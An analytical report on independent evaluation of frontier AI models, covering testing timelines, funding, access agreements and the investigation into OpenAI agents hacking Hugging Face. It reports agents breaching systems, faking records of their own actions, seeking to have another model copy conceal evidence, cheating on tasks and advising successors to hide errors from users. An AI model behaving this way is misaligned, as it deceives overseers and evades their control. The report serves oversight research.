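A researcher in Nairobi could use a safe harbour without moving to San Francisco or applying for a US licence, but permission to test a model doesn't provide the resources to do it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* examined who designed twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and who controlled their computing power, data, funding and model access. Only two reached high independence: Sunbird AI's work on speech recognition in Uganda and the South African project SAfriSenti. African teams controlled both the design and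 the resources in each. Teams that controlled only the design never got beyond partial independence.

The sample is small, and by the study's own account, its definition of independence already includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Still, the projects show two problems that an access law could fail to address. None documented access to an unreleased model, and every project that relied on outside resources had them only for a limited time.

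Joint testing by governments had a similar problem. For a July 2025 exercise on AI agents led by Singapore and Britain, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran the models. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. There is also no record that Canada, a rich country, ran models in any of the three published exercises, so national wealth doesn't fully explain which countries ran them. Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles.

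The study concludes that access without control can recreate dependency. A legal right of access could do this if it let African researchers contribute data while licensed firms elsewhere chose the questions and wrote the conclusions. Security rules might shut those researchers out altogether, since export controls can stop foreign nationals from seeing some information, and the highest level of assurance may require security clearances.

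Better terms would give each participant direct access to the model, computing power, responsibility for at least one part of the evaluation, and written access terms lasting several years. They would also let participants publish separately and keep using the tests they helped build. A compulsory fund could pay for this, and Kalkar and colleagues already want the fund to consider an evaluator's experience with the people a system affects. But national legislators have little political reason to spend the money abroad. They would have to see that a test that fails in Kiswahili can miss dangers in a model their own companies sell worldwide.

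## Does dependence on access change what evaluators examine and say?

The case for a legal right of access is strongest if evaluators who need a company's permission examine less, or say less, than they otherwise would. Up to August 2026, companies' terms clearly limited what evaluators could examine. There is much less evidence that evaluators softened their reports to keep their access. The best of it is an admission by METR and Redwood Research about how they wrote up one investigation. No company is publicly known to have dropped an evaluator over a critical report, though outsiders would struggle to find out if one had.

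### From informal pilots to regular access

In early 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic let the Alignment Research Center (ARC) team that later became METR test early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. The team couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 or test the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, that ARC would need to do both before it could reliably judge the released model's dangerous abilities. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, nobody formally expected the results to inform the decision to release.

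METR's list of evaluations then has a gap of almost 17 months. Companies may have shut METR out, but it was also short of staff and could not promise to test every major model at short notice. Other outsiders did get access during that time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, quotes Google's statement that outside groups tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in early 2024. OpenAI's outside red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, started on GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch. Red-teamers often probe a model by hand, which can find surprising faults but doesn't replace a large set of standard tests.

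Access became much more regular after that. METR lists 17 assessments done in partnership with AI companies and published from August 2024 to August 2026. Ten are reports on particular models, and the other seven include reviews of companies' risk reports and the Hugging Face investigation. Some of the 17 came out after the model's release, so the count overstates how often METR could have influenced a launch.

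This access was also uneven. All ten reports on particular models concern OpenAI or Anthropic. METR published three more reports without any company's involvement, all on Chinese models that anyone can download. A company that never invites METR may therefore face less outside scrutiny than one that invites it and imposes restrictive terms.

### How many days evaluators got

The table shows how much time outside evaluators had to test some of the main models released since 2024. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max figure comes from METR. The others come from a compilation by miclchen, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the compilation and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual figures could be wrong.

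| Model and release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI; three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
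| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 10 days from first access to draft report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, including at least two or three days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

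Almost all of these periods are well short of the 20 business days that the EU's code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. The GPT-5 evaluation came closest. METR got its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release, but delivered preliminary results after about three weeks. A shorter test may be enough for a small update, which METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be, but it is harder to justify for a new flagship model.

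Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days with models where they used to get weeks. The published figures don't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week in early 2025 to two or three weeks later that year, while AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6. There are few figures after April 2026, and many system cards don't state how long outsiders had, so testers may well have seen a decline that is missing from the public record.

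Even these figures can overstate an evaluator's usable time. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. OpenAI told METR on 11 November to treat the later version as final, but said the next day that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. Most of the results in the published report therefore came from tests that METR had to rush after the warning, regardless of how much it wanted to learn.

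In one case, an evaluator decided that it had too little time to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch, and has indicated that it had less than 12 days for testing. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. Apollo's refusal protected its reputation, because Anthropic could not cite a favourable verdict from a rushed test, but Anthropic still released the model without Apollo's assessment.

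### Risks that evaluators left out

Evaluators' choice of topics also depends on what companies let them see. METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max left out "lab sabotage", in which a model undermines work inside the company that built it. METR had considered this risk for GPT-5 and in a review of Anthropic's risk report. It explained that deciding which kinds of sabotage to cover was getting harder, and that a convincing assessment might require much closer collaboration with the developer.

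For the risks it did cover, METR relied partly on OpenAI's word. It sent OpenAI a list of questions, and OpenAI replied that it had not trained the model in ways that would directly encourage it to hide its reasoning. OpenAI also said it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and that it had shared any techniques known to drastically improve the model's performance. METR said it had not verified these answers and was assuming they were true. It had no independent way to check whether OpenAI had told it everything, so its conclusion that the model posed little risk depended partly on OpenAI's honesty.

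METR had better access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but a similar gap remained. OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught these incidents. But if OpenAI caught fewer incidents with later models, those models might be safer, or they might have learned to evade its monitoring. METR wrote that evaluators can't distinguish between these explanations in an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

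Brundage and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field, with outside assessments mostly examining what models can do rather than a company's security, controls and governance. Restricted access is one reason, since a model's abilities are the easiest thing to study with ordinary access. But capability tests are also the most developed part of the science, and evaluators such as METR began by specializing in them. If companies had granted broader access in 2024, evaluators would probably have examined more than they did, though not everything they now say they want to examine.

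The evaluators could not study these topics properly on the terms they had, and METR said so in both of its reports. None of this shows that evaluators avoided a topic to please a company.

### Whether governments got better terms

Britain's AISI and the American CAISI have also relied on voluntary agreements for access. State backing does not seem to have brought them more time than a small nonprofit gets, even though a company that turned them away would risk annoying a government that could respond with a law.

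AISI, for example, received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before the launch. Apollo Research, which has no government behind it, also got less than a week. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice". For Opus 4.6, AISI had three working days, which is 15% of the time in the EU code. That was probably no more than Apollo had, and Apollo considered its own time too short for a formal assessment. In three days, AISI could have rerun tests built for earlier models, but would have had little chance to follow up on anything unexpected.

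Government institutes may have gotten repeat access to models more easily than nongovernmental evaluators. AISI tested three successive Anthropic models in less than five months, while METR's list has no separate report on a Claude model's capabilities between April 2025 and September 2026. METR did spend part of that period reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, with access to confidential documents. Neither kind of evaluator had a right to the access it received.

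This comparison covers mostly Anthropic, because it stated the institutes' testing times in its system cards. A company that disclosed nothing could have given AISI anything from an afternoon to a month. The institutes could also have received confidential information that was never published. The evidence therefore shows that government involvement doesn't guarantee a long test, but it doesn't show how deep the governments' access was.

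### Who pays for evaluations

Dependence on money could also affect what evaluators say, even if they had all the access they wanted. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which is on the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that did it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 others, or a little over two per system card.

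The same outside evaluators appear in the system cards of several developers, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. One study found that a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provided much of the funding, a significantly greater concentration than chance would produce. An evaluator that lost one of these funders might have few others to turn to, and a funder with ties to an AI company could influence several evaluators at once.

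However, the study can only cover what companies and funders disclose. Companies write the system cards, so the study would miss an outside evaluation that a company chose not to mention. It may also count a quick automated test and a month of expert work as one evaluation each, in which case the 68% is a poor measure of how the effort was divided. Most importantly, knowing who paid for an evaluation doesn't show whether the money changed its findings. Testing that would require comparing what differently funded evaluators concluded about the same model.

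METR has gone further than most to avoid financial dependence on AI companies. According to its funding policy, it relies mainly on donations and refuses money from AI companies, as well as gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include foundations, individuals and AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI.

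METR uses the free model access it accepts from companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so if a company withdrew it, METR would lose more than the chance to test that company's next model. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in six days on the Hugging Face investigation. Three investigations on that scale each year would cost about $1.2 million in model use alone. METR could perhaps raise the money from donors, but a smaller evaluator probably couldn't.

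Free credits are less worrying than fees because METR can't pay salaries with them and has no reason to seek more than its work requires. A company could still threaten to withdraw them, but there is no public evidence that any has.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation at OpenAI after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented example of how access affects an outside inquiry. METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, and their report has an unusually detailed appendix on what they received and when.

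The agreement limited them to seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a reasonable question, although the answer could make the incident look less like a fault in the models.

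The agreement left out other topics from METR's proposal. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI said in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it had brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, and other advisers to validate key findings.

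Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they reviewed came from that one week. OpenAI had a reason to end on 13 July, the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. But agents had used similar message boards during training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

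This end date made even the permitted questions harder to answer. By the time OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, agents had gained administrator control of a system that stored them, which would have made the messages easier to delete or edit. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages much, but they couldn't check because they had no records of that later period.

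OpenAI originally planned to host the investigators on its premises for two days. It then invited them back twice and gave them more to work with each time. The transcripts in the table record what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning. The token limits capped how much text the investigators could process with AI models each minute.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Limit per minute | State of the investigation |
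|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | 40 million tokens | The full set of messages arrived late on the last day; no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million tokens | A clearer picture, but most of the agents' activity seemed to be missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million tokens | A nearly complete set of records for the period under review |

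After the first visit, the investigators asked for a broader set of transcripts. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option, saying it would need much more time to assemble the data. On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete their records were. They picked 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack. They then looked for the agents that had written those 15 messages, but could identify the agent for only three. OpenAI later ran a larger check and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

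OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. When METR repeated its check with a new sample of 100 messages, it could link 99 of them to agents in the larger set. It also learned that some agents had successfully faked parts of the record of their own actions. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the report would have omitted this finding, and the investigators could not have said how much else was missing.

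The records may have been late because of confusion rather than reluctance, since OpenAI's staff were busy and still investigating a complex incident. OpenAI also gave the investigators more in August than it had agreed to in July. They got some of this by noting in their drafts what they lacked. OpenAI invited them back after one draft noted doubts about the data, and again after the next noted that most of the activity was missing. Being able to tell readers about the gaps seems to have given the investigators some leverage in this case.

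Even with extra time, the evaluators still depended on OpenAI. They could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They also had to ask for each set of data because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. To analyse the transcripts, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR acknowledged that it would have struggled to tell if the model had been misleading it.

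### What OpenAI removed and what the investigators changed

OpenAI let METR and Redwood describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. A paraphrase can preserve the main point, but readers can't use it to check whether the investigators read an ambiguous passage correctly.

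Other redactions made parts of the method impossible to check. The investigators estimated that 7.5% of the agents' running time was missing because the computers the agents used had been reset. They thought 3% to 4% was more likely, but OpenAI redacted their reasons to protect its intellectual property. The difference matters little to the conclusions here, but a company could do more damage by redacting the reasons behind a disputed finding.

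Evaluators and companies can end up arguing over redactions when a trade secret is also evidence about a model's risk, according to a person who described past dealings to Reuters. The Hugging Face report, including the investigators' opening assurance about redactions, shows the result of such arguments, but it doesn't show how often the investigators won.

The most direct evidence that dependence affects what evaluators write comes from a footnote by METR, which explained that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that it does not want to discourage them from sharing information about serious incidents. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but these concerns influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

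The footnote describes both a private and a public motive. METR needs access to do its work, but everyone else also benefits if companies invite outsiders in after an incident. An evaluator with no concern for its own future might therefore have made some of the same choices. Either way, the wording readers see depended partly on how AI companies might react to it.

In its earlier reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that OpenAI's review had not led it to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. After the Hugging Face investigation, it said it had made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Some of this feedback was probably useful, since OpenAI knew its own systems and found evidence the investigators had missed. Without the earlier drafts, readers can't tell whether the changes made the report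 more accurate or just gentler.

The admission shows that the investigators held back in how they presented their work, but not that they hid a finding. They would have had reason to deny hiding one, but their account is more believable because they also had reason to leave out the footnote and included it anyway.

### Critical reports and continued access

METR raised concerns about Anthropic's work without losing access, which suggests that companies don't routinely punish criticism. In October 2025, METR (2025) published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's team said it largely agreed with METR's review and an internal one, though it didn't endorse every concern. Anthropic published both reviews alongside its report without waiting for everyone to agree.

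Anthropic invited METR back to review its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its March review, METR (2026) thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but gave substantive feedback in several key areas. METR (2026) also assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including whether the company had struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's interest in transparency. An evaluator that feared losing access would have had a reason to avoid that subject.

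METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's report on automated research and development was harsher. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Anthropic still took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report later that month, but most of that work must have been done before the review came out. METR's report on Claude Opus 5.5, published that September in partnership with Anthropic, is better evidence that the criticism didn't end the relationship.

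OpenAI also kept working with METR after unflattering findings. In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if successful cheating counted as success. It considered neither estimate robust. OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information, but METR published this account. A month later, OpenAI brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and in November 2026, after METR had reported on the hack, OpenAI signed a new agreement with it.

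These cases are evidence that serious criticism doesn't always lead to exclusion. But they all involve METR, which may be the evaluator whose absence people would notice most. Dropping METR after a harsh review would attract attention, while a company could stop inviting a little-known biosecurity firm without anybody writing about it.

The timing of the reviews may also explain why Anthropic tolerated them. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and METR's review of the sabotage report came out on 12 March, so the criticism could embarrass the company or improve its next report but could not delay the launch. A better test would be a case where an evaluator publicly advised against releasing a model and then got access to the next one, but there is no clear public example.

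### What remains suspicion

Some of the worry about evaluators' independence rests on general statements from people who know the field. Lawrence Chan said evaluators have to stay on companies' good side, and Rumman Chowdhury said privileged access has a downside, but neither pointed to a particular finding that an evaluator had changed or withheld. Their accounts, which the footnote in the Hugging Face report supports, make it more plausible that evaluators restrain themselves, but don't show how common this is.

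Praise for a company is a poor guide to whether an evaluator has held back, since an independent evaluator might also want to reward a company for opening up. METR called its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward" and said the Hugging Face investigation set an excellent precedent. This praise can look suspicious, but METR also described serious limits on its access in both reports. It may have meant what it said, because outsiders had never had such access to an AI incident before.

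METR's three reports on Chinese models, which didn't require the developers' permission, offer only a weak test of whether dependence affects what evaluators say. If METR wrote more harshly about those models, dependence might explain the difference, but so might differences between the models and companies, or METR's having less information about how the models were built. A fairer test would compare what several evaluators concluded about the same model when only some of them needed the company's goodwill. Drafts from before and after a company's review would be even more useful, but only the evaluator and the company have those.

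Exclusion is also hard to detect because evaluators keep many of their dealings with companies secret. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) explains that at METR's strictest level of confidentiality, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, what the model can do and when they will test it. This protects unreleased models, but if a company cancelled such a test after seeing a worrying result, most of METR's own staff might not know. Evaluators could publish a yearly count of the requests each company refused, without identifying any model, unless their contracts also made those refusals confidential.

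## Do companies keep voluntary promises of access?

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access an employee has. No law required them to, so the outcome is a good test of voluntary promises. By December, Anthropic had come close to keeping its promise with one evaluator, METR. OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluators on narrower terms than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, and one of the four was complaining publicly about its access.

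### What the companies promised in September

Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Reuters reports that he wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". He allowed redactions of sensitive or confidential material, but not of findings that merely made the company look bad. Altman followed on 12 September, pledging that OpenAI would match Anthropic and give evaluators "employee-like access".

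That phrase is imprecise because employees differ in what they can see. The fairest comparison is probably with a company researcher who does similar work. That researcher can usually message colleagues without asking permission, search internal documents and follow up on anything odd.

Later that month, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence", and on 22 September it said outside groups could assess its models during training instead of only before release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted that the company named no partner and set no terms of access.

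On 29 September, President Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump has called "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but according to Reuters the accord has nothing on how to conduct the evaluations. A company could arguably satisfy that measure by giving a friendly consultancy a week of access to a model that is already released.

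The September pledges are therefore a much better test than the accord of whether companies keep their promises. OpenAI later said its agreements with evaluators supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz points out that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge, and he fears that it is backing away from that pledge.

### The October negotiations

On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had been asking for much more control than their leaders had promised. Anonymous sources described strict editorial demands on 5 October and a softer position from Anthropic by 8 October, and neither company fully contradicted these accounts in its reply.

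Anthropic said that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions with evaluators, so the phrase may still describe some of them. Anthropic also keeps the right to approve reports by new firms, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's pledge. A new firm may well misunderstand something, but Anthropic could correct the mistake by commenting on a draft and would not need the power to block the report.

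OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, which does not rule out seeking approval over particular passages. Reuters saw one contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Technology companies routinely ask their contractors for this, but the information covered may include most of an evaluator's evidence.

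The companies also worried that embedded evaluators might take secrets to a rival. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. This might prevent some leaks, but it would also show the company what the evaluators suspected before they had finished investigating. Staff might say less in an interview if another employee were watching.

### Anthropic's agreements with METR and Faculty

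Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, largely matches Amodei's pledge. METR's six embedded staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic can redact their reports but not veto them. The clearest shortfall is that METR can't see the models' architecture, though this is a shortfall only if Anthropic's own risk teams can see it.

Six people with access to a company's records may not be able to read them all. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security firms. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said the team would have as many risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results to go through as an employee does, while also designing its own evaluations. He expected it to spend most of its time keeping up.

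Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell thought the comparison was unfavorable to the company. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and procedures that regulators have developed over decades. He proposed judging Anthropic by whether it admits more evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and said companies rarely grant such access voluntarily. Strand is right that the access is unusual, and the problem Krell describes is easier to fix than a lack of access because METR or another evaluator could add people.

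Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture's Faculty on 18 September, before settling what evaluators could see or how they would report. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies have other business together. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, it could claim a right to approve Faculty's reports.

Faculty may end up doing much more of the testing than METR, because the $1 billion or more that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest would pay for far more than six people. METR's terms may therefore not be typical of outsiders' work at Anthropic.

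### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The company wrote in a post quoted by ITPro that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with engineers. This is much more than outside evaluators had in most earlier tests, but "some of the same" resources is a weaker promise than employee-like access.

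#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team wants to find out whether models attempt subversion, Apollo's term for undermining the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them or their successors. That is 24 person-months of work, compared with at most 18 person-days for the three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack.

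UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team can examine relevant code and datasets, as well as records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Apollo can also query checkpoints saved partway through training. But the access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because the information is unflattering.

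The agreement also restricts how Apollo can use what employees say. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It must either establish the fact independently, perhaps from the system's logs, or ask OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

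This rule has a reasonable basis, because employees can be mistaken or speak about things they know only second-hand. But when the evaluators also can't see the logs, OpenAI can keep an accurate and important statement out of the report by declining to confirm it. Readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

#### Transluce

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually specific terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff would review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They would have access to a handful of models, raw reasoning traces, and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Six weeks is longer than the 20 business days in the EU code, although the six weeks include Christmas and New Year.

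Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and its checks can cover security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. However, Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions.

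The most serious restriction is that Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish any results about it. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an internal model but caught it in released ones, the public report could cover only the released models. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may act on them, but outsiders couldn't check whether it did.

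#### METR and Goodfire

METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, records of what the model did in training, and reports from the monitors. METR decides what to investigate within that run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment of how well its monitoring works.

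Goodfire will study the internals of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and it will publish some of what it learns.

The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. Dashes mark terms that remain unclear.

| Agreement | Length and scope | Evaluators and staff contact | Payment | Publication | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Company risk assessment, from October 2026 | Six METR staff with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | None | METR decides; Anthropic can redact but not veto | METR can question redactions publicly |
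| Anthropic and Faculty | Tests of models and safeguards, with investment planned over five years | Access undecided when announced | Anthropic pays Accenture | Undecided when announced | — |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four months; four claims about subversion | Six Apollo staff; OpenAI chooses which employees they can question | —; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Two reports, with redactions and limits on using employees' statements | Apollo can explain publicly how limits affected its conclusions |
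| OpenAI and METR | One training run; a second assessment planned | — | None | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | — |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks; OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI approves Transluce's team and the researchers it meets | None; OpenAI covers computing power, devices and workspace | Redactions; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI executives, then the board's safety committee |
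| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Goodfire researchers work with OpenAI's | — | Mainly for OpenAI staff, with some findings published | — |

Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each evaluator. Different tasks need different access. For example, an evaluator of alignment tests has less use for source code than one studying a training run. But differences in tasks don't explain the differences in publication rights as easily. Apollo and Transluce both study unreleased models, but only Transluce has announced a complete ban on publishing results about internal models.

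### Contact with employees after the dismissals

OpenAI's restrictions on contact with staff are the clearest departure from employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

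Apollo can speak freely about confidential matters only with employees on OpenAI's approved list. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo must also keep a record of formal conversations and work on OpenAI's computers. These rules would help OpenAI trace a leak, but they would also identify an employee who wanted to raise a concern in confidence.

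OpenAI replied that assessors can suggest people to add to the list and ask to talk to others. It also has a process for confirming things that evaluators learn informally. These procedures don't help much when an evaluator has never heard of the person who has the important information.

OpenAI fired three safety staff in October, which gave employees another reason to be cautious. OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information, but two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, say they were fired over their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face hack.

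The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If the rules on sensitive information covered what an employee could tell an evaluator, the same conversation could both break the rules and help an investigation. OpenAI could have had a legitimate reason to act if someone shared secrets that the evaluators didn't need. Without knowing what the employees disclosed, outsiders can't tell whether the company punished them for leaking secrets or for speaking candidly to evaluators.

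Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more careful. Someone who isn't on the approved list now has to weigh the value of speaking to Apollo against the risk of losing their job. An employee on the list may still be unsure how much they can say. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a rule that protects honest answers to its embedded evaluators.

All three former employees said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from its promise. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. He is in a dispute with OpenAI, so he is not a neutral witness, but Transluce's description of its access supports his main point.

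### Apollo Research's complaint

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, made the argument public in a social media post. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment "to be one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Chen said this access included the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open.

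Another OpenAI employee said the "part" was the complete training run of a frontier model, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). This need not contradict Meinke. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning to shape its behavior. A full reinforcement learning run is therefore a very large undertaking, but still only one part of one model's training.

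The important question is whether that run gives Apollo enough evidence for its task. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that OpenAI said in November Apollo would assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

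A reinforcement learning run is a good place to study the first claim. In earlier joint research, Apollo and OpenAI found that, as this kind of training continued, models could increasingly favour what they thought a grader wanted over what users asked for. OpenAI has reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising later versions to hide errors from users.

The run would help less with the other claims. Apollo could test the model's checkpoints and see whether monitors caught bad reasoning during training, which would allow it to assess parts of the second and fourth claims. But if Apollo gets only this run, it can't assess the third claim, because training records don't show what models did when OpenAI's employees used them for ordinary work.

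Researchers at Nightingale similarly called the access insufficient in a memo, and expected that Apollo would probably have to report an inconclusive result. Outside experts told TechCrunch much the same, according to Infobae. Nightingale's view was predictable, since it had already criticised the programme in November, but the mismatch between one training run and the third claim is easy to see without relying on its memo.

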